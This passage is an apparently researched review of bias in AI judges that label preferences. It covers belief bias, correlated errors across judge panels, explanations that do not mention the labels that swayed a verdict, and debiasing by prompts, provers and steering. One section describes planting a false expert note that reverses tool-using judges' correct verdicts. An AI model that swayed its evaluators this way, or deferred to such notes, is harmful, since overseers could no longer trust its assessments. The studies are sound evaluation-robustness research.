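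The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. Asking for a chain of thought raised the correlation between judges to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, since the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies.

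These figures leave out the errors that matter most here, which are those that judges share with most people. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a shared mistake counted as a right answer, and a judge that reasoned better than the majority would lose marks. The study shows that judges depart from human opinion together, but it could entirely miss a belief bias common to people and judges.

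Stronger judges make fewer errors, but they are more likely to make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

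Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open models, at 0.07 on average. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three strong judges. On a second data set, about safety, the strong judges were much less accurate and the mixed panel beat them, 71.3% to 68.0%. A mixed panel seems more useful when the best judges are unreliable.

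Using independent judges might not correct belief bias on conflict items, because a vote amplifies whatever most of the judges tend to do. If nine independent judges were each right 30% of the time, their majority would be right only about 10% of the time. To correct the bias, the panel would need enough judges who don't share it.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. To reveal belief bias, that set would need conflict items labeled according to logic, because labels based on human agreement could contain the same bias. For factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel is likely to agree on something false, then sends the riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence.

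### Do tools protect a judge from a suggested verdict?

A judge that can run code or query a database has less need to rely on its existing assumptions. *Grounded but Not Immune* tested whether this makes its verdicts hard to sway. Four judges with tools assessed whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and automatic checks determined the correct verdicts. The researchers then added a false note saying a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's.

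The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the work as failed. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

In most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals (67% and 75%), the judge investigated, wrote down the right conclusion, then deferred to the note. These judges also changed their verdicts more often when they had taken more steps. The correlation was weak, though, and harder tasks could explain it, since they may require more steps and leave more room for doubt. The two open-weight judges reversed their verdicts less often after longer investigations. They also more often invented support for the note or stopped looking too early.

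A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also reduced how often a note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other influences. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for each criterion barely helped, leaving harmful reversals at 16%.

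These judges deferred to someone else's claims, while belief bias comes from what the judge already believes. But the study does show that a judge can gather the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Because judges can defer to others, if a developer shows the judge a human reviewer's verdict before asking for its own, the developer learns very little from their agreement.

The notes seemed to have less effect on tasks that came with executable tests, though the researchers didn't directly measure how easy each task was to verify. Prose arguments rarely come with such tests, so tools may offer less protection there.

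### Do a judge's explanations reveal the bias?

A developer might hope to detect a judge's bias by reading the reasons it often gives for its verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labelled each text with a source or date, then swapped the labels.

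On the questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when its label was 2025 and the other's was 1950, and 42% with the labels swapped. On the stories, Gemini chose the first one 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% with the labels swapped. Yet none of the judges' explanations, in any condition, mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

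The prompt asked the judges only to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, so it did little to encourage them to mention anything else. Both models are fairly old, and 100 pairs is a small sample. Still, a developer who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the labels affected the verdicts.

The result for Gemini seems to conflict with the study of fallacies, where labels hardly affected it. The tasks may explain the difference. In that study Gemini rated the logic of one comment at a time, but here it chose between two stories with contrasting labels, and taste in stories is easier to influence than a judgment of logic.

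A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries that paraphrased each other, with labels attributing them to a language model or an older program. When a false label left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still used language that matched the label. For three of the other models, the share was 10% or less. The study also reports that explanations changed by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). That is implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict, so the measure may be faulty.

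Tapwal and colleagues had the judge write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, that it could not change later. The judge then scored the summaries from these notes alone and ranked them by score. When the researchers showed false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges using the ordinary method changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% for judges using locked notes.

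Some of that stability may come from calling more ties. Without labels, judges with locked notes declared a tie on 82% to 94% of the near-identical pairs, while the ordinary method produced almost none. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a method that produces many ties might be less useful for preference labels, which need a winner. Locking the notes also would not remove a belief bias already in them. If a judge adds a missing premise while taking notes, it will score the argument as if the argument had included it.

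A judge's explanation is more useful as an argument to check than as an account of why the judge made its decision. When the model wrongly accepted the syllogism about cows and birds, its explanation didn't mention that the conclusion was believable, but it did include the fact the model had added to the premises. Anyone who compared each step with the premises could find that error without knowing what caused it.

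## Which debiasing methods from psychology work on AI judges?

A developer could try to change how a judge reasons, rather than catch its mistakes from outside with debate, panels or human checks. Psychologists have long tried to change how people reason by warning them, giving them clearer instructions, asking them to consider the opposite, making them take more time, and training them. Researchers have since tried a version of each method on language models, and some help judges resist irrelevant cues such as fake citations. But a search found no test of any of them against belief bias in a judge, so the case for using them against it depends on how similar the biases are.

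### Can instructions make people more logical?

Students in the 1983 experiments were told to accept a conclusion only if it necessarily followed, but they still showed strong belief bias. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues later added a fuller explanation of logical necessity and reported that it helped. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994), by Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard, reports three experiments that checked this result. Belief bias persisted despite the added explanation in the first two, the second of which was an exact replication of the earlier study. In the third, elaborated instructions that did not mention logical necessity reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

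Even that partial success may not reflect better reasoning. Heit and Rotello repeated this kind of experiment in 2014 and fitted a signal detection model to the results. The instructions changed people's criterion for saying "valid" but not how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

When a judge compares two answers, an instruction that makes it more reluctant to accept any argument counts equally against both, so its choice stays the same. To help, the instruction would have to narrow the gap between the judge's criteria for believable and unbelievable conclusions. The imaginary reasoner described earlier picked the valid argument 42% of the time when only the invalid one had a believable conclusion. Halving the gap would raise that to about 60%.

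Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, point out that attempts to reduce belief bias have often failed, and that the successes have not replicated. They suspected that the problem was partly poor communication. When they subtly changed the task's wording, accuracy improved strongly in both trained and untrained people. That fits a result with GPT-4o. After a rewording that added only politeness, the model solved 65 of 100 syllogisms it had previously failed. Some apparent belief bias, in people and in models, may come from misunderstanding the question.

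### What happens when a judge gets a warning?

In the most detailed test on judges, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. One was a warning in the judge's prompt that named and described a bias and told the judge what to disregard. The other was self-critique, in which the judge gave a verdict, reasoned step by step about whether a particular bias had affected it, and then decided again.

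The judges, Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, were each tested for seven biases, with 500 items per bias. Four biases came from earlier work: favouring the answer that comes first (position), the longer answer (verbosity), the answer that a majority supposedly prefers (bandwagon) and the answer with a more positive tone (sentiment). The researchers added authority, confidence and formatting. For these three, they had another model embellish the wrong answer and make the right one plainer. For example, in a question about charging a phone past 100%, the right answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one cited a made-up 2021 paper documenting that phones die.

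The table shows scores averaged over the three judges. The scores measure accuracy, except for position, where they show the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Bandwagon | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% |
| Sentiment | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
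| Authority | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Confidence | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by as much as 15 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. Warnings were less reliable, improving 13 combinations, leaving one unchanged and making seven worse by at most 1.8 points. All three judges did a little worse after a warning about formatting.

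Much of the benefit of warnings comes from their effect on authority bias. On the other six biases, warnings raised scores by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for self-critique.

The standard prompt already told judges to avoid any potential bias and to be as objective as possible, but Gemma still chose the right answer on only 51% of the authority items, about the same as chance. A general request for fairness isn't enough. Naming the bias helps, including in self-critique. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias" instead of a specific one, its average improvement was a little over half as large. On verbosity, its score rose by 0.8 points with the general question and by 4.6 with the specific one. A developer who doesn't suspect belief bias would probably get less from self-critique than these results suggest.

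The gains may also be partly an artefact of the test. In every authority, confidence and formatting item, only the wrong answer had the feature being tested. A judge that always picked the plainer answer would score 100%, despite having a new bias against citations. Ruling this out would require adding pairs in which the right answer has the citation. Similarly, a test of belief bias needs items in which the right conclusion is the more believable one, because a judge could get full marks on conflict items alone by always choosing the less believable conclusion.

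### Why did an early warning beat self-critique on authority?

With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 authority items wrong. Self-critique corrected 28 of those errors (26.4%), while the warning corrected 62 (58.5%). Self-critique never turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the warning did so three times, judging by the final scores.

Self-critique failed to correct Claude's verdict on a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. The right answer, worded hesitantly, was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Claude chose the wrong answer, which was that Wakefield documented a link in a 1998 *Lancet* paper. In its critique, Claude wrote that the paper was fraudulent, had been retracted by the journal and had confirmed nothing. But it also wrote that it might have chosen the answer for its relevance to the question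 rather than its air of authority, so it reported no bias and kept its verdict. Yin and colleagues found that self-critique on authority typically failed in this way.

The proposed explanation is that the warning leads the judge to discount the citation before it reaches a verdict, whereas a critic has to work out afterwards why the judge chose as it did. This is hard to determine, and the choice can usually be explained without bias.

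The critique and the warning also differed in their instructions, not only in their timing. The critic had to assess whether the decision showed bias and treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. The warned judge had to decide which answer was factually correct and ignore references altogether. A critic with the warned judge's instructions might have caught the Wakefield error, because it already had the information that the paper was fraudulent. Giving judges the same text either before or after their first verdict would show how much timing matters.

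A judge could explain away belief bias even more easily. If it accepted an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, it could say that it chose the answer because the conclusion was true, and the conclusion often would be true. This is a reason to warn the judge about the bias before it decides, or to have the critique assess the argument rather than the judge's motives.

Belief bias was not among the seven biases, and the authority results may be a poor guide to it. The authority warning works by getting the judge to use its own knowledge of phones or vaccines, but in belief bias that kind of knowledge causes the error. A warning against belief bias would have to make the judge set its knowledge aside, which judges have not done well. In the swapped-reference study, most of GPT-4o's accuracy loss remained even when the prompt told it to use only the reference.

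### When do debiasing instructions make models worse?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using four families of bias. The effects differed greatly.

| Family | Example | Measure | Change with debiasing prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option in an opinion question | Independence from option order | +40.5 |
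| Social | Assuming a stereotype when the facts are unclear | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Information processing | Letting order decide a comparison of two items | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Judgment | Moving an estimate towards an irrelevant number | Accuracy | −4.4 |

The prompts worked best where the model only had to ignore the order of the options, plausibly because that instruction specifies exactly what to do. A model warned that a shortcut is unreliable still doesn't know the right estimate, so it may overcorrect. Belief bias seems closer to the shortcut case, because a model can know that believability is irrelevant without knowing whether the conclusion follows.

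Huang and colleagues calculated each change, including the 4.4-point fall, by comparing a neutralising prompt with a biased one, so these figures don't show what a warning adds to an ordinary prompt. On the judgment items, "accuracy" means giving the same answer as without the biasing cue, which may not be the best answer. The three models are also well behind current ones. Results barely changed on the information-processing items, which most resemble a preference judge's work.

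Worked examples can do much more harm. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, added misleading sentences to questions in finance, medicine and law, such as a claim that most people think the wrong option is correct. On the finance questions, which asked whether a central bank statement favoured tighter or looser policy, GPT-4o's average accuracy was 61.5%. A plain warning about the bias raised it to 72.0%, but examples contrasting biased with unbiased answers lowered it to 24.5%.

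With two options, 24.5% is far below chance, so the examples must have steered GPT-4o towards the wrong option. It may have copied the biased answers it was supposed to avoid. Each condition had only 100 questions, but the same kind of examples also lowered average accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Plain warnings helped all four models on these questions.

Lyu and colleagues propose self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, which follows a procedure that doctors and psychologists have recommended for people: recognise a bias, analyse it, then deal with it. The model checks each sentence of the prompt for possible bias, identifies the type, rewrites the prompt, and repeats these steps until it finds no more bias. GPT-4o's accuracy on the finance questions rose to 95.0%. But simply asking it to rewrite the prompt without the bias achieved 92.5%, so most of the gain came from removing the misleading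 sentence. With belief bias, there is no such sentence to remove, because the believable conclusion is part of the answer, and a judge that rewrote it would be assessing a different answer.

### Does considering the opposite help?

People often fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested whether prompting people to consider such possibilities would reduce bias. One experiment looked at how people assessed new evidence on social issues, and another at how they tested their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite corrected more bias than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Explicit instructions worked, as did materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

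The clearest counterpart in models comes from *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used another of Peter Wason's tasks. In that task, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by proposing more triples. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tends to test 8, 10, 12, which fits that guess and can't expose the mistake, rather than 1, 2, 3, which could. This tendency to look for support is a form of confirmation bias.

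The study tested two methods that had helped people. With "think in opposites," the model had to pick a property of its last triple and propose one that was opposite in that respect. With "dual goal," it had to find two complementary rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. Across the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first method and 57% with the second. For the five that didn't, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second. So the methods transferred well only to models that reasoned before answering.

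In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried a much simpler prompt, asking ChatGPT that question after it had answered. In one case, ChatGPT had assigned "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John. When asked if it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another, it had answered a medical question about a nonexistent disease, and after the prompt it said that the disease appeared to be fictional. When asked about the claim that too much choice makes people unhappy, ChatGPT mentioned the research that contradicts the claim only after the follow-up question.

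A judge needs a prompt that overturns wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results but did not measure this. ChatGPT's replies about the names and the disease began with an admission that it could be wrong. If its replies about correct answers would begin the same way, the admission does not help decide which verdicts to change.

The human research also suggests that it matters what people think about before they make a second guess. In an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, people estimated a fact, considered why they might be wrong, and estimated again. According to Hills, combining these two estimates improved accuracy about ten times as much as combining a first guess with an ordinary second one.

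Simply asking a model for more answers doesn't seem to reduce its bias. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked six model configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for five weighted estimates instead of one. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

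One item shows why. GPT-6.1 Sol put the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2%. In a separate run, it gave five estimates in a single response, ranging from 0.5% to 5% and averaging 1.925%. Because they came from the same response, they were variations on one opinion rather than independent estimates.

A counterexample is the useful opposite to consider when judging an argument. A developer could instruct the judge to look for one before deciding which answer is better, even when the conclusion seems true. This instruction is more specific than "could you be wrong?" and, like "think in opposites", it produces something the judge can check. None of these studies tried it on a judge, but it seems the most promising of the psychological methods for belief bias.

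### Do judges do better when they think for longer?

Evidence on whether more time to think reduces people's belief bias is mixed. Limiting people to ten seconds increases the bias on syllogisms, but time pressure made no difference to the effect of belief in experiments with "if" statements. Some researchers hoped that a hard-to-read font would make people think more carefully, but when another group repeated their experiment 16 times, the only consistent result was slower answers.

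More reflective people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve than about ones they believe, and *Better but still biased* (2015) attributes this to their willingness to reason analytically as well as their ability. Asking someone to think harder might therefore improve their judgments of unbelievable conclusions but barely change how often they accept believable ones.

Thinking has clearer benefits for judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using the pairs of answers in RewardBench. The results below are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

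| Accuracy on RewardBench | No thinking | No thinking, with rubric | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Thinking used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as judging without it. Seven worked examples used about eight times as much and raised average accuracy by less than half as many points as thinking did. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking, so thinking doesn't make up for a lack of ability. On safety, a rubric helped more than thinking, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge can't infer on its own.

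Jayarao and colleagues also inserted six kinds of bias into the 4-billion-parameter model's task and measured how often its verdict stayed the same. Consistency averaged about 91% with thinking and 85% without it. The largest improvement was for verbosity bias, where consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%.

These results support thinking as a general precaution, but not as a remedy for belief bias. RewardBench's reasoning items are mostly mathematics and code, where knowledge of the world seldom suggests a wrong answer. Thinking can also improve performance without reducing a bias. In the rule-discovery task, Qwen3-32B succeeded 41% of the time with thinking and 33% without. But with thinking on, it made about seven tests that agreed with its guess for every one that could contradict it, compared with two for every one when thinking was off. Jhaveri and colleagues concluded that the gains from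 thinking did not come from less confirmation bias.

Chain-of-thought reasoning reduces belief bias on syllogisms, but it also made GPT-4o worse at accepting absurd reference answers. This reasoning seems most useful when the prompt also includes instructions for how to use it.

### Does training carry over?

Brief training can help people with some reasoning errors. Esther Boissin, Wim De Neys and colleagues found that a short explanation of a well-known trick question about the price of a bat and a ball helped many people answer similar questions correctly, even when they had to respond intuitively. Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that a single session with a training game or video reduced several biases, including confirmation bias, and that some of the benefit lasted at least two months. Neither study used syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

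Jamie Prowse Turner and Valerie Thompson found in 2009 that people did better on syllogisms after learning to draw diagrams and practising on just five problems. The content of the training seems to matter. In a 2002 experiment on matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards that a rule mentions, training people to resist the tempting answer helped, but lessons in logic had no effect.

*Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies in which people were taught the law of large numbers, which says that larger samples are more reliable, and then evaluated everyday arguments with conclusions they might or might not agree with. Belief bias disappeared when people wrote a justification of how strong an argument was, but remained when they rated the arguments on a scale. An AI judge might likewise write a sound analysis and then give a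 score that reflects its beliefs. Developers could check for this by comparing the analysis with the score.

Fine-tuning a model is the nearest equivalent to training a person. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests that models had proposed under the "think in opposites" prompt. The trained models discovered more rules even without the prompt. They also did better on a new task, working out which objects switch on a machine, although prompting them directly helped more. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with up to five retries after a wrong answer, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% and the original solved 33%. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter model was small and not statistically significant. This is better evidence of transfer than most human studies offer, but the models were solving problems, not judging answers.

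Training can also target specific judge biases. Yin and colleagues also tested RBD-8B, a separate critic that other researchers had trained to detect four kinds of judge bias. On the three new biases, its feedback lowered accuracy in five of nine judge-bias combinations. Its feedback was also unreliable on the biases it had been trained to detect. It raised all three judges' scores on verbosity but lowered them on position, where Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trains the judge itself, using controlled variations of each bias so that it learns to separate an answer's quality from irrelevant cues. For belief bias, that would mean training on the same form of argument with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

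### Could an instruction to ignore belief do harm?

A preference judge usually must consider whether an answer is true. If a user asks which medicines are safe to combine, an instruction to ignore whether conclusions are believable could lead the judge to reward a dangerous falsehood because it follows from a false premise. Yin and colleagues' warnings avoided this problem by telling the judge to concentrate on facts.

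Even a small loss of factual accuracy could cancel the benefit of instructing a judge to ignore belief. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs depend on facts and 50 are conflict items. If the instruction raised accuracy on the conflict items from 30% to 80%, it would correct 25 labels. If it also lowered accuracy on the factual pairs from 95% to 92%, it would spoil 27. The developer might still prefer the new labels, because the errors on conflict items would all train the model toward the same mistake. But the new errors could also have a pattern, if the judge began to favour surprising claims.

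Steering Qwen2.5-32B towards logic involved a similar trade-off, since its accuracy rose on conflict items but fell on the others.

A judge may not be able to ignore what it believes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that once models had learned a biasing fact about a user, they couldn't accurately work out what they would have decided without it. People have the same difficulty with hindsight. The models did much better when they could send the question, without that fact, to a fresh copy of themselves. A developer can use this method to hide a user's opinion from a judge, but not to hide what the judge already knows, such as that penguins are birds.

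A safer instruction would separate truth from validity. The judge could first say whether the premises are true, then whether the conclusion would follow if they were, and weigh the two according to what the user asked. "Does it follow that regular walking protects the heart?" is about validity, while "Is walking good for my heart?" is mainly about truth. The two judgments would still influence each other. In *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, people in five experiments judged conclusions by either logic or believability, and a conclusion's validity affected how believable they said it was. The same may be true of models, since steering how a model judges validity also changed its verdicts on truth. Developers who try this instruction should therefore test it on ordinary factual questions as well as on conflict items.

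## What works by changing the model, the task or the training data?

A language model told to ignore its beliefs when judging an argument may be unable to. Developers can also remove the words that evoke those beliefs, use a program to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, change the model's activations as it runs, or retrain it. Several of these methods nearly eliminate belief bias on syllogisms. But almost all the tests used short logic problems, while a judge that supplies preference labels usually reads ordinary prose.

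### Hiding what the argument is about

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) includes this argument: some fish are penguins, all penguins belong to the class of birds, therefore some birds are fish. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is false. Replacing the nouns with letters gives "Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore some C are A," which has the same form but no content to believe or disbelieve.

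Maraia and colleagues tested models on syllogisms written with words and with letters. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus belief bias. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 50.8 with words and 83.2 with letters, and Mistral-7B scored 30.2 and 85.0. Using letters removed the influence of belief, but the models still made other errors. Mistral-7B, for example, accepted every valid argument written in letters and about 30% of the invalid ones.

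A program can avoid those errors too if someone translates the argument into logical notation:

∃x (Fish(x) ∧ Penguin(x))

∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x))

Therefore ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Fish(x))

The first line means that at least one thing is both a fish and a penguin, and the second means that every penguin is a bird. To test the argument, a theorem prover assumes that both premises are true and that the conclusion is false, meaning that nothing is both a bird and a fish. But by the second premise, the thing that is both a fish and a penguin is also a bird, which contradicts that assumption. The premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is valid. The prover would go through the same steps if the predicates were called A, B and C.

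However, a language model usually has to write the notation, and in this case the model mistakenly treated "class of birds" in the premise and "birds" in the conclusion as different terms. Nothing then connected the penguins to the conclusion, so the solver correctly reported that the mistranslated argument was invalid.

The model must also accept the program's result. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) gave models a tool that allowed only valid reasoning steps, which greatly reduced content effects. But GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes rejected a conclusion it had derived with the tool, calling it nonsensical.

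### What happened at SemEval?

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from Task 11 of the 2026 SemEval competition, part of an annual series of shared tests for language software. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and believability. One syllogism has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion that every canine is a mammal, which is true but doesn't follow. The simplest subtask was to judge whether each of 191 new English syllogisms was valid. The other subtasks added irrelevant premises, used 12 languages, or did both.

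For the validity subtasks, the organisers ranked systems by this score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect here is an average of two kinds of accuracy gap, both in percentage points. One is between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity, and the other is between valid and invalid arguments of the same believability. A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 3 would score 39.8.

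At least nine teams scored 100 on the simplest subtask. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters, then used a program to look up its form in a table of the 24 valid syllogisms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also scored 100 with a table of valid forms, and another team did so by training a small classifier.

In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to translate arguments for a theorem prover. On 500 of the training problems, they compared this method with having the model judge the arguments directly.

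| What decided whether the argument was valid | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from the original words | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| The model, from its own logical formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| The prover, from the model's formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The model was much better at translating arguments than at judging them. Its formulas also kept names such as "computer", so they still showed what each argument was about when the model made the decision itself. On the official test, the full system was 95.3% accurate but ranked 19th of 35.

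### Is the SemEval score a good measure?

A single mistake could lower a system's score by 42 points. Two systems with 99.48% accuracy (one error in 191) scored 57.68. Another system made four errors and scored 95.81. Its content effect was only 0.02, so its errors must have been spread almost evenly over the four groups of arguments.

Kartáč and colleagues analysed this problem by simulating systems that were equally accurate on every group. Chance alone makes the measured accuracies differ, and the expected content effect is about

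200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

where a is the true accuracy and N is the number of problems in each group. With 98% accuracy and 48 problems per group, this gives 2.3, which is enough to cut the score to about 45. Only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show. A bigger test would help, but even with 1,000 problems one error would cost a perfect system more than 15 points.

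The content effect also includes errors unrelated to belief. A system that called every argument invalid would have a content effect of 50, even though it ignored both logic and believability. Akinfaderin and Diallo got a similar result when they combined votes from five model-and-prompt pairs with a solver.

| Accuracy (%) | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
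|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.9 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 3.4 |
| Solver alone | 50.5 | 53.9 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 26.3 |
| Vote, with solver deciding 3–2 splits | 95.6 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 2.9 |

Used alone, the solver had by far the largest content effect, but believability changed its accuracy by only about two points, and in the opposite direction from belief bias. It rejected almost half the valid arguments because translation errors usually break the link between premises and conclusion. They rarely make an invalid argument valid. On the 76 problems where the vote split 3–2, the solver overturned 30 verdicts, 19 of them correctly. In the other 11 cases, it rejected a valid argument.

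The answer key is also open to dispute. Kartáč and colleagues describe this argument: no birds are fish, and every bird is an animal, so some animals are birds. The task assumes that the things it mentions exist, so the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion. But the key marks the argument invalid because it doesn't have the standard structure of a syllogism. Gemini 3 Flash was right by the ordinary definition of validity to accept an almost identical argument about bikes and vehicles, but Muhamad and colleagues treated its answer as an error and attributed it to plausibility bias.

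### Why is ordinary prose harder to translate?

Translating SemEval's arguments caused problems even though each one explicitly states its two premises and conclusion. The sentence "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flowers are plants or only that some aren't. In French, "dog" and "canine" both became *chien*, which turned one premise into "all dogs are dogs".

Answers to ordinary questions are harder still, because people often leave out premises. In "Walking lowers blood pressure, so it's good for your heart," the conclusion doesn't follow unless the translator adds a premise, such as that anything that lowers blood pressure is good for the heart. Refusing to add any premises would make nearly every argument invalid. But a translator may be more likely to add the premises an argument needs when the conclusion is believable. The prover would then approve the argument,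 and belief bias would enter through the translation instead of the verdict.

Many good arguments are also not deductive. A doctor might reason from several studies to a probable conclusion, and first-order logic has no simple way to express how strongly the evidence supports it. A prover therefore seems most useful to a preference judge on the parts of an answer presented as deductions, with every added premise listed so someone can check it.

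*Thinking in Schemas*, by Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), proposes a less formal method called Boethius. A model first works out the logical form of the premises, then applies that form to the argument and assesses its validity. It writes its reasoning in a partly formal style that a person can audit. The researchers report that Boethius improved accuracy and substantially reduced the content effect, both in large models given only examples in the prompt and in smaller models trained to follow the method. A judge could use Boethius without a separate prover, but would still have to identify the argument's form correctly.

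### Can steering make a model reason from form?

Another approach changes the model's activations as it processes the argument, without changing the argument itself. One example is the vector that Bertolazzi and colleagues built to separate validity from plausibility. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested a related method on eight small open models. They recorded activations on 2,400 training syllogisms and subtracted the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations at different strengths, including negative ones. The table gives the best result for three models and their accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deductions from several premises.

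| Before → after steering | Syllogism accuracy (%) | Content effect | ProntoQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 | 49.6 → 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 62.2 → 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 | 53.6 → 56.4 |

Steering made Gemma's errors more even but slightly more frequent, and lowered its score on the other test by ten points. Gemma's score also fell from 92.0% to 85.6% on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can identify cases where formal logic and factually acceptable inference differ. Across the three models, steering raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 2% to 12% depending on the model and language.

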